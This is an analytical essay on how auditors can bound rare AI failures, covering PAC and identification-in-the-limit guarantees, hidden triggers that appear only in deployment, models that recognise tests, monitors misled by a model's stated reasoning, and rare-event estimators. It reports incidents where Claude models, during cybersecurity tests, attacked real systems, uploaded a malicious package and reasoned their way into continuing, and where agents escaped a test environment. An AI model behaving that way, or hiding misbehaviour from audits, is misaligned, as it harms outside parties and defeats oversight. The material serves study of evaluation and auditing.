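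Dividing δ as in Angluin's batches also solves this problem. At look number j, the auditor calculates the exact upper limit on the failure rate from all the probes so far, including any that failed, with δ/2^j as the allowed chance of error. If δ is 5%, all the limits hold together with at least 95% probability, so the auditor may stop at any look for any reason. For example, suppose the auditor looks after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 probes, and one probe fails before the first look and none fail after it. The limits are 0.56%, 0.32% and 0.18%. The final limit is about 50% higher than the 0.12% that a single planned look at 4,000 probes would have given, because the auditor was free to stop early.

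Halving the share each time is wasteful if there may be many looks. The shares δ/(j(j + 1)) also add up to δ but shrink more slowly. Using them in Angluin's procedure reduces the tenth batch from 988 probes to 766.

### Why a fast rate gives no stopping date

An auditor might hope to avoid these corrections by tracking how fast the conjectures' errors fall. If they fall quickly, it seems reasonable to extrapolate to the point where they become negligible. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) studies such learning curves, which show how the expected error falls with the number of examples when the distribution stays fixed. A PAC bound instead covers the worst distribution for each sample size separately, and that distribution can change as the sample grows.

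Suppose the auditor conjectures "never" until the first failure and then works out the exact rule. If the trigger set has probability q, the expected error after m random probes is about q(1 − q)^m. For any fixed q, this falls exponentially. With q = 1/4,096, it halves every 2,839 probes. For a fixed m, however, the expected error is largest when q is about 1/m, where it is about 0.37/m. A PAC guarantee has to cover every q, so its error bound falls in proportion to 1/m, although the error for each fixed q falls much faster.

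The faster rate doesn't help the auditor decide when to stop, because it depends on q. If q is one in a billion, the expected error halves only every 693 million probes. After a million probes, the record will almost certainly look the same as for a system with no triggers.

Bousquet and colleagues call a rate *universal* if it holds for every distribution consistent with the hypothesis class, though its constants may depend on the distribution. They prove that, for all but trivial classes of one or two rules, errors fall either exponentially, in proportion to 1/m, or arbitrarily slowly.

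Finite classes are in the exponential group. Let γ be the smallest nonzero error of any rule in the class under the distribution. The argument behind the finite-class bound shows that the probability that some wrong rule fits all m probes is at most |H|(1 − γ)^m. In the twenty-feature example with uniform inputs and no limit on the number of conditions, every wrong rule differs from the true twelve-condition rule on at least 128 inputs, so γ is 1/8,192. About 204,500 probes are then enough to eliminate all the wrong rules with 95% probability. But if the system never misbehaves, the closest wrong rule differs on a single input, and the same calculation gives about 26 million probes. The number needed depends on the true rule, so the auditor can't calculate it without already knowing that rule.

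For the agent that accepts expired credentials up to some limit, a small change in the class can alter the rate at which errors fall. If the limit must be a whole number of days, examples from a fixed distribution eventually settle every difference that matters, and errors fall exponentially. If the limit can be any length of time, the gap between the longest expiry accepted and the shortest one rejected shrinks but never closes, and no learner can guarantee a rate better than 1/m.

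An auditor who assumes nothing about which inputs trigger failures can still keep a log of known failures. Under any fixed distribution of text inputs, the probability of meeting a failure that isn't in the log approaches zero as the sample grows. But Bousquet and colleagues cite a result that no learner can guarantee a rate for this decline. For any learner and any proposed rate, there is a distribution under which the learner is slower than that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

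Similar rates hold for identification in the limit. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, study learners that must also keep their data private. They note that a learner can identify, at an almost exponential rate, any countable class that is identifiable from positive examples, again with constants that depend on the distribution. They also recall that, without a privacy requirement, independent random examples make no more classes identifiable than Gold's arbitrary sequences do. So if "any expired credential" is one of the possible rules alongside every fixed number of days, failure reports alone are not enough to identify the rule, even when they are a random sample of failures.

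### Convergence in chance

A method *identifies the truth in chance* if, whatever the truth is, its probability of giving the right answer rises towards 100% as the sample grows. Statisticians call such a method *consistent*. The Encyclopedia treats this as the probabilistic counterpart of identification in the limit. Like that standard, consistency alone doesn't provide a rule for when to stop, because the sample size needed for a given probability may depend on the unknown truth.

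For example, an auditor can answer that the system "never" fails until a probe finds a failure, and "sometimes" after that. If the failure rate is zero, this answer is always right. If the rate is q > 0, the answer after m independent probes is right with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m, which approaches 1 as m grows. The method is therefore consistent, but by the rule of three it takes about 3/q probes to become 95% reliable, and the auditor can't calculate that number without knowing q.

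More data can make a consistent method less reliable for a while. The Encyclopedia calls this a *chance reversal* and gives the example of a vaccine trial whose chance of correctly finding that the vaccine works drops from 90% to 80% when the number of patients rises from 1,000 to 1,500. The same can happen in an audit if the auditor passes a system when no more than one probe in a thousand has failed. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05% passes 91% of the time with 1,000 probes but 74% of the time with 1,999, because the auditor still allows only one failure. According to the Encyclopedia, the philosopher Konstantin Genin showed that common statistical methods have such reversals, and that investigators can often keep them below a chosen size.

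These results assume independent draws from one distribution. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, dropped that assumption and studied when a learner's long-run average error can approach zero whatever the true rule is. Hanneke constructed a learner that achieves this for every source of data for which any learner of its type can, provided that it continues to see new inputs after training, even without labels. No learner that stops updating after training can do the same, so an auditor who submits a final rule and stops there is in the weaker position. Hanneke also argues that no consistent test can determine from the data whether their source allows this kind of learning, so the auditor has to assume that it does.

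## When the inputs that matter lie outside the test distribution

A long clean record puts an upper bound on q, the trigger set's probability in testing, but users care about r, its probability in deployment. A bound on q gives a bound on r only under an exposure assumption, which the test record cannot confirm. Except where noted, we again assume that outputs are deterministic and the auditor's verdicts are correct.

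### What each standard assumes about exposure

A PAC guarantee carries over to deployment if inputs appear in the tests as often as they will appear in use. Identification in the limit requires only that every input appear eventually, however rarely. The learner will still succeed even if an input that users send a million times a day appears only once in the audit, after a billion other probes.

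In the twenty-feature example, suppose that one group of users sends 20% of all requests, and that every request from this group meets the twelve conditions and therefore fails. If everyone else's requests cover the inputs evenly, r is about 20%. For an auditor who draws inputs uniformly, q is still 1/4,096, and the chance of seeing no failure in 900 probes is 80%. After seeing none, the auditor would correctly report with 95% confidence that q is at most 0.33%, even though about a fifth of all requests fail. Trying all 1,048,576 inputs would expose the fault regardless of how many requests the group sends.

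Even if the frequencies differ, r is at most w × q as long as no input is more than w times as common in deployment as in the tests. With w = 10, an auditor who has shown that q is at most 0.1% can conclude that r is at most 1%. For the user group, w is about 820 if the group sends its 256 possible requests equally often, so showing that r is at most 1% would take about 246,000 clean probes. But the auditor has to know something about deployment to put any limit on w.

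Neither guarantee covers an input that the auditor never presents. Suppose the list of twenty features omits a twenty-first, such as whether an agent's network is the real internet, and that this feature has the same value in every test. An auditor who tries all 1,048,576 combinations on the list has then covered only half of the possible inputs. The tests cannot reveal a trigger that requires the other value, and the auditor cannot tell from the record that a feature is missing.

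### Two systems with the same test record

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly an auditor can misjudge the risk in deployment. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1, and the risk is the average loss in use. L is the *loss gap*, the difference between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs. The argument compares a safe system with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on its trigger set:

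1. A random test input falls outside the trigger set with probability 1 − q, and there the two systems respond in the same way. All m probes miss the trigger set with probability (1 − q)^m, and the auditor then has no evidence about which system is under test.
2. The systems' deployment risks differ by rL. If the auditor's estimate lies nearer to the wrong system's risk, it is off by at least rL/2.
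3. If both systems are equally likely, an auditor without evidence picks the wrong side half the time, whatever the method.
4. The average error is therefore at least ½ × rL/2 × (1 − q)^m. The error for at least one of the systems must be as large as the average.

This gives the bound for a passive auditor, one who only draws inputs from the test distribution:

error ≥ (rL/4)(1 − q)^m.

If q = 0.00001, m = 10,000, r = 0.2 and L = 1, then (1 − q)^m is about 0.905, and the bound is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045. For at least one of the two systems, the auditor's estimate of the failure rate is therefore off by an average of at least 4.5 percentage points.

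The true minimum is about twice as high. After a clean record the auditor gives the same estimate for both systems, so the two errors total at least 0.2 and average at least 0.1. Multiplying by 0.905 gives 0.09. Srivastava's derivation gives a smaller figure because it counts no error when the estimate is closer to the right system's risk.

The same 10,000 clean probes support a valid PAC guarantee that q is at most 0.03%. This guarantee is compatible with the bound because the two concern different distributions. After about 300,000 probes, the auditor has a 95% chance of having hit a trigger, and the bound falls to 0.0025. If q is zero, however, the bound stays at 0.05 for any number of probes.

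These worst-case results show what an auditor cannot rule out from test outputs alone. Srivastava acknowledges that they do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers.

### Scattered triggers and correlated ones

An auditor who picks each input in light of earlier results might expect to do better. To show that this can fail, Srivastava imagines a trigger set scattered at random, so that each input has probability q of being a trigger. Whatever the auditor tries next then has the same chance q of being one, and m probes find a trigger with probability at most mq. The bound for this auditor is

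error ≥ (qL/4)(1 − mq).

With the same numbers as before, this is about 0.00000225, or about 20,000 times smaller than the passive bound, because r no longer appears in the formula. When triggers are scattered at random, every input is equally likely to be a trigger, so the trigger set's average probability is q under the deployment distribution too. Scattered triggers are hard to find, but we should not expect them to be more common in deployment than in tests.

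If the 256 triggers in the twenty-feature example were scattered in this way, the user group's 256 possible requests would include 0.06 triggers on average, and the group would expect about one failure in 4,096 requests, like everyone else. Under the original rule, every request from the group causes a failure, because the twelve features that define the trigger also describe the group. A large gap between r and q comes from this kind of correlation between triggers and deployment.

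The correlation can arise without anyone arranging it. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car that met little snow in testing goes to a customer in a snowy region. Selection can also produce the correlation. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) studies models that predict the results of experiments, so that designers can pick the most promising candidate without testing them all. The candidate with the best prediction is often one whose prediction is too optimistic. A statistical safety margin with a nominal error rate of 20% worked on random candidates, but it failed for the selected candidate in up to 99% of deployments. An audit that checked the selected candidates was wrong in at most 15%. If an audit of a language model judged only single answers, users create the same problem when they generate ten answers and keep the most convincing one.

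The proof of the adaptive bound has a gap. After m probes without a hit, it assumes that the trigger set's average probability in deployment is still q, although the auditor now knows that those m inputs are safe. If an application accepts only 500 different inputs, an auditor can try them all and calculate the risk exactly, but the formula still gives an error above zero. Srivastava assumes that the auditor cannot sample from deployment, but the auditor could still know which inputs the application accepts.

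The proof therefore requires deployment traffic to be spread over more inputs than the auditor can try. If each input becomes a trigger independently, and the auditor has already tried inputs that make up a share s of deployment traffic, the remaining average is q(1 − s). The published bound then holds if s is at most one half, because the derivation again leaves a factor of two unused. A chatbot that accepts arbitrary text will normally meet this condition easily, but a narrow application may not.

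The bound also applies only to triggers without a pattern. If a trigger depends on at most twelve of the twenty features, 54,264 well-chosen inputs are certain to reveal it, whatever the test and deployment distributions are. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that have many equally good ways to do a task. A few queries can separate even a large number of possible behaviours if the behaviours share enough structure. But if each candidate behaviour differs from the others only in a few hidden places, the auditor has to search through the candidates, and the work grows in proportion to their number.

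Deliberate concealment can make the problem worse. Srivastava shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a system can misbehave on every deployment input while any auditor with realistic computing power and access only to inputs and outputs has at most a negligible chance of telling it from a safe one.

### What access to deployment and to internals would add

Srivastava's proposed remedy is to look inside the model. A *detector* reads the model's internal activity and flags inputs that seem to be triggers. Its quality γ is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. A perfect detector has γ = 1, and one that guesses has γ = 0. To estimate the deployment risk to within ε, with an allowed chance δ of missing that target, the theorem asks for

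m ≥ 18 ln(12/δ) / (γ²ε²)

inputs from deployment, and as many again from the test distribution. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, a perfect detector needs about 987,000 of each.

An auditor who has inputs from deployment can usually run the system on them and observe the outcomes. Hoeffding's bound then gives the same precision from 18,445 deployment inputs, without a detector or any test inputs. If the system fails on none of the first 299, the auditor can already bound the deployment failure rate at 1% with 95% confidence. So when outcomes are visible, the deployment sample is enough to estimate the failure rate, and the detector adds little.

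A detector could be useful when the auditor can't see the outcomes, such as when harm takes months to appear or judges overlook it. But the auditor then needs another source for how much harm a trigger does. The theorem estimates this from the test inputs, where triggers are rare. At q = 0.00001, 987,000 test inputs contain about ten triggers, and the proof treats the average loss on those ten as if it were an average over all 987,000. The correction for the detector's mistakes is also biased in general. If the detector is right 90% of the time on both triggers and other inputs, and 20% of inputs are triggers, the formula gives an average loss on triggers of about 0.78 when the true value is 1.

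If the test sample only resembles deployment, the estimated risk can be off by an additional τL. Srivastava defines τ as the largest difference between the probabilities that the test and deployment distributions give to any set of inputs. For the user group in the twenty-feature example, a uniform sample has a τ of about 0.2, which is as large as the failure rate.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) gave other reasons to want access to a model's internals. They argued that findings from outputs alone depend on which inputs the evaluators think to try, and that methods using internals find unusual failures more reliably. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of access by training neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied the networks' size, the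 number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see.

In an experiment on 1,500 small classifiers, queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. But access was decisive for catching a developer who reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor asked about. More queries of the same kind don't remove this threat to the audit's evidence. Because the classifiers were small, the size of the benefit may not carry over to large language models.

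The third audit tested for lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Letting the auditor see one hidden layer rather than none made the crucial difference. Seeing more layers did not always help it detect kinds of lies that were missing from its training data. A detector thus needs its own exposure assumption, because it learns from known failures and may not recognise new ones.

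### When the model could be any function

Choosing test inputs cleverly is useless if a system's answers on some inputs carry no information about its answers on others. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for audits of group fairness. The auditor compares how often a platform decides in favour of members of two groups. After the audit, the platform may swap in a different model, as long as it gives the same answers on every input the auditor tried. The auditor wants a result that still holds after the swap.

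The difference between the two groups' rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. If the platform's model may be any function, the width of the range that remains possible after the audit is

2 − (f₁ + f₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are the shares of each group's inputs that the auditor has tried. Trying 10% of each group leaves a width of 1.8. Narrowing it to 0.1 takes 95% of each group. Only the number of inputs from each group enters the formula, so no strategy for choosing inputs within a group can beat choosing them at random. A related result covers models that can fit any answers on the audited inputs and still predict well elsewhere.

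Random sampling is still a poor defence, because it matches other methods only in that they all perform badly. The theorem does not undermine the PAC guarantee for the model the auditor tested, and a modest random sample still estimates that model's rates well. But the sample barely constrains a replacement that only has to match the recorded answers.

Real models are more regular than arbitrary functions, and Godinot's doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, examines how much this helps an auditor. The experiments used four families of models for tabular data, from linear models to collections of decision trees, on three datasets. On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted best left little room for manipulation, so an honest provider would probably choose a model that is already easy to audit. A provider who wanted to evade the audit could choose settings that made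 it hard, usually losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. An auditor can therefore benefit from regularity but cannot rely on it when the provider gains from evasion.

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the benefit can be when nobody swaps the model. Its method estimates the gap between groups in how well the system ranks texts from or about each group. It trains two stand-in models that fit the system's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest. It then queries the real system on the texts where the stand-ins disagree most.

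On a hate-speech classifier with a planted bias, the method estimated the gap to within 0.02 after 144 queries on average, while random sampling balanced across groups took 5,956. For GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's professions from biographies, the method took 340 queries and random sampling took 1,748. With a looser tolerance of 0.05, the difference on the biographies was smaller, at 148 queries against 212.

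These savings apply to averages over known groups, within fixed pools of about 50,000 texts. Many texts contribute to each average, and the stand-ins can use each answer to predict the answers on similar texts. They cannot predict a rare trigger this way if it has no effect on similar inputs, and the method never considers texts outside the pool.

### Systems that recognise a test

If a model can recognise tests, its triggers can be correlated with deployment in a way that makes r much larger than q. When a model misbehaves only if its situation looks like real use, even a very large audit may contain no triggers, while most inputs in deployment are triggers. An auditor therefore needs to know whether models can tell tests from real use, and whether their behaviour depends on it.

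The evidence that models can tell tests from deployment is fairly strong. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. In each model, the classifier for the best layer scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information about the difference, but not that the models use it. Some of that information may also come from incidental differences in style between the two sets of prompts.

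Evidence about behaviour is more mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies, including three from 2025. Needham and colleagues found that models can often detect when they are being tested, and Chaudhary and colleagues found that larger models are better at this. Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it detected a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This shows that the problem can exist and that access to internals can help, but the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model themselves.

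Knecht and colleagues reported in 2026 that stating that they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. According to the same review, Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A high recognition score is therefore weak evidence that test results are misleading. Because a model can also tell a test from ordinary use without mentioning it, a low rate of stated recognition is weak evidence that the results are sound.

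At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was reasonable if the evaluator couldn't measure how this recognition affected the model's behaviour. An auditor who can vary the cues that suggest a test, while holding the task fixed, can check whether the behaviour changes with them. If it does, the auditor's rule for predicting the behaviour should include whether the input looks like a test. If it doesn't, the auditor has evidence only about the cues that were varied, and the model might be using others.

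### Incidents caused by mistaken test conditions

In 2026, several Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. These details suggest a different problem from a hidden trigger set off by real-world conditions.

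In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret on its intended target and then, in four runs, attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one.

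Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), covered three of the incidents and treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that reading and found that the models had also misbehaved, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and by pursuing the task recklessly. It concluded that it had inferred too much about the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

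Srivastava's hidden trigger belongs to a system that looks safe on every other input. The models Anthropic audited, by contrast, had shown milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier tests, did not try to conceal what they did, and kept to the task they had been given. But the earlier alignment audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that both contained mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. That combination had probability zero under the test distribution because nobody had thought of it.

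Once the incidents were known, Anthropic could do what the auditor in the twenty-feature example does after a first failure, and change one circumstance at a time. It reran Opus 4.7 from points in the original record:

| Change to the record | Reruns in which the model acted against the real company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
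| A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| An instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

This model's behaviour depended on whether it had permission, not on whether the target was real. In contrast, stronger signs that its surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. An auditor who had tested only one of these models would have learned the wrong rule for the other.

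Anthropic also rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures estimate how often the models fail *when the circumstances arise*, and are probably too high because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour. In Srivastava's terms, Anthropic has a rough estimate of the loss on triggers but no estimate of r, how often triggers occur in use, so it cannot calculate the risk.

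The newer models did severe harm in the simulation only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Here, recognising the test may make a model look more dangerous than it would be in use, which is the opposite of the usual worry. But Mythos 5 had also written that its environment was simulated while it was attacking real systems. If a model can mistake real systems for a simulation, its behaviour in simulations is relevant to its behaviour outside them. The replication cannot show how relevant, because every run in it was a simulation.

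The same stated belief misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads records of other models' work. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, but about 50% when Mythos 5's written reasoning was removed. An auditor who had measured the monitor's catch rate on ordinary failures would have badly overestimated its catch rate on this one, so correcting for a judge's mistakes also depends on exposure.

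Correct configuration would have prevented these four incidents, but not every incident of the kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. Outsiders can also rarely repeat the one-change-at-a-time experiments. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days to investigate and, according to Goyal and colleagues, could not query the main model involved.

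Anthropic has since added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, and expects that other gaps remain. The new test gives one known combination of circumstances a positive probability under the test distribution. Rare-event estimators and auditing agents can search for combinations that nobody has listed, but only among the inputs they can generate.

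## Searching for failures that random probing misses

If the trigger set has a probability of 10⁻⁸ under the test distribution, an auditor needs about 300 million random probes for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. The auditor can instead sample suspicious inputs more often than the test distribution would, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. Another option is for a language model to question the system and follow up on anything odd, which can uncover a failure but doesn't estimate how often it occurs. Both approaches need failures to have some pattern that a search can follow, because no adaptive search does much better than random probing when triggers are scattered at random.

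### Drawing suspicious inputs more often

Let P(x) be the probability of input x under the test distribution, and let F(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. In *importance sampling*, the auditor draws inputs from a different distribution G, the *proposal distribution*, which favours inputs that seem likely to fail. Because

q = Σ P(x) F(x) = Σ G(x) × [P(x)/G(x)] × F(x),

the auditor can estimate q by averaging F(x) × P(x)/G(x) over inputs drawn from G. If G makes a failing input fifty times as likely, that failure counts for one fiftieth as much.

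Suppose the auditor in the twenty-feature example correctly suspects six of the twelve conditions, and draws half of the inputs uniformly and the other half with those six features fixed at the suspected values. One probe in 126 then fails, instead of one in 4,096. Weighting each failure by 1/32.5 brings the estimated failure rate back to 1 in 4,096.

The uniform half protects the auditor against a wrong guess. If one of the six suspected values is wrong, no input in the targeted half can trigger misbehaviour. An auditor who used only targeted inputs would then estimate a failure rate of zero, however long the audit ran. The formula is valid only if G gives some probability to every failing input.

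Importance sampling helps much less when the auditor finds no failures. In this mixture, a trigger set can be up to twice as probable under the test distribution as under G. After 2,995 probes without a failure, the auditor can therefore limit q only to 0.2%, which is worse than the 0.1% that ordinary random sampling would give. With the same probes, the auditor can lower the limit to about 0.003% only by assuming that every trigger meets the six suspected conditions.

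*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by DNV, a company that certifies industrial systems, describes a method for testing vehicles, drones and other machines. The method combines such a mixture with a PAC-style upper limit on the failure rate. In simulations of a cruise-control system and a drone, it gave tighter limits than ordinary random sampling. DNV notes that the limit holds only if the simulator is realistic and the chosen distribution of operating conditions is appropriate.

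### Reaching a rare failure in steps

*Multilevel splitting* breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. The auditor needs a score s(x) that measures how close the system comes to failing on input x, with failure at a score of τ or more. For levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ,

Pr(s ≥ τ) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

If there are eight levels, and a tenth of the inputs that pass each level also pass the next, the result is 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸. The auditor can estimate the eight factors as follows:

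1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the test distribution, and set the first level at the score that the best 100 reach.
2. Discard the other 900 and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again.
3. Change each copy at random, in proportions that match the test distribution, and reject any change that takes the score below the current level.
4. Set the next level at the score that the new best 100 reach, and repeat until the level reaches τ.

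If the changed copies were as good as fresh independent draws, the estimate would have a standard error of about 27% of the true value. Random sampling would need about 1.4 billion probes to be that precise, while splitting would need fewer than a million, even with 100 changes to every copy.

But splitting helps only if the score rises as inputs get closer to causing a failure. In the twenty-feature example, an input that meets eleven of the twelve conditions produces the same good behaviour as one that meets none. An auditor who sees only the outputs cannot rank these inputs, so splitting does no better than random sampling. An auditor with access to the system's internals might construct a score from them, if the internal activity changes as more of the conditions are met.

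### Checking the estimators against known probabilities

Wu and Hilton posed this estimation problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used three very small models and eight distributions of random text. The rare event was a particular token (a word or part of a word) becoming the model's top prediction. To find the true probabilities, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. They then chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, usually too few for random sampling to produce the token even once.

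Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extends it to rare events. The main version of activation extrapolation splits each internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat random sampling.

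Importance sampling still requires finding at least one failing input, which can be impossible even when the probability of failure is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but its probability can be estimated by treating the output as random. They are therefore still interested in methods that don't need an example of the failure.

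In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* studied the same models over the same range of probabilities, but applied multilevel splitting to the models' internal states instead of to text. The score was how far the chosen token was ahead of or behind its closest rival. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and so gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

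Splitting usually did best when the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates roughly equally. Recombination did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates. An auditor worried mainly about missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer recombination. Wu and Hilton had avoided the problem of zero estimates by adjusting every method's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, but Parulekar and Liu point out that an auditor in practice doesn't know the true probabilities.

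Each method fills the gap in the data with an assumption. Recombination assumes that the two parts of the internal state are independent. Parulekar and Liu's version of splitting assumes that the internal states follow a fitted distribution with a particular shape in its extremes, where the auditor has hardly any samples to check that shape. Some of the states that splitting reaches may also not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits. Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain at the low end, since an event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

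All these methods estimate q for a distribution the auditor chose, not the deployment probability r. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could meet in deployment. If no input were more than a million times as common in deployment as under that distribution, showing that q is at most 10⁻⁸ would limit r to 1%, and accurate estimates of tiny probabilities would make it feasible to show this. But the distribution would include many bizarre inputs, so the definition of failure would have to exclude anything the model might do by accident.

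### Rare responses to a single prompt

When a model's outputs vary from run to run, a prompt that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, sampling its words at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

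Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the responses to estimate such probabilities with fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They also mixed the original model back in, so that the altered one could still produce every answer the original could. The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

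The estimates varied with wording. For one request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand with the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings. Ordinary sampling supported the high estimates, but 10,000 samples are too few to check an estimate of 5 in a trillion. The main comparison also left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answer. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about that prompt and even weaker evidence about similar ones.

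*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting that leaves the model unchanged. The method pauses many responses partway through and groups them by how likely they seem to turn harmful. If a high-risk group has a total weight of 0.01, the method might continue it as ten copies with a weight of 0.001 each. It might cut ninety low-risk responses with a total weight of 0.9 down to ten with a weight of 0.09 each. The estimated probability of a harmful response is the total weight of the responses that turn out harmful.

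This estimate is *unbiased* however the auditor groups the responses, so it would be right on average over many repetitions, but that is a weak guarantee for a single audit. Ordinary sampling is also unbiased, yet if an event has probability 10⁻⁸, 10,000 samples give an estimate of zero 99.99% of the time and an estimate 10,000 times too high almost all the rest of the time. A good grouping makes such extremes less likely. The auditor can also change the definition of a harmful response and reuse the same samples, but the result still applies to only one prompt.

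### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A system may face far more queries in deployment than in testing, and a few of these may be much more dangerous than any the auditor tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the most dangerous test queries to forecast how dangerous the worst deployment queries will be. For each query, they measure the *elicitation probability* p, the probability that a response shows the behaviour in question, and convert it to a score:

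ψ = −ln(−ln p).

*Extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima, predicts that for many distributions, a plot of the logarithm of the share of queries above each score is close to a straight line among the highest scores. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If ψ follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third each time queries become ten times as rare. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 10⁻²·⁷, and one in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. An auditor with 1,000 test queries could therefore forecast a serious risk without having seen a harmful response.

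In their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific answer, because this takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether any query would elicit the behaviour more than half the time. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response across all queries, which can be high even when no single query is very likely to produce one.

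The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the pattern among the top ten scores continues beyond them. Attackers who adapt their queries would violate the first assumption, and a hidden trigger could violate the second. In the twenty-feature example, every input has an elicitation probability of either 0 or 1, so a sample with no failures gives only zeros and there is no trend to extrapolate. The method suits risks that grow gradually from query to query, not failures that appear only under a precise combination of conditions.

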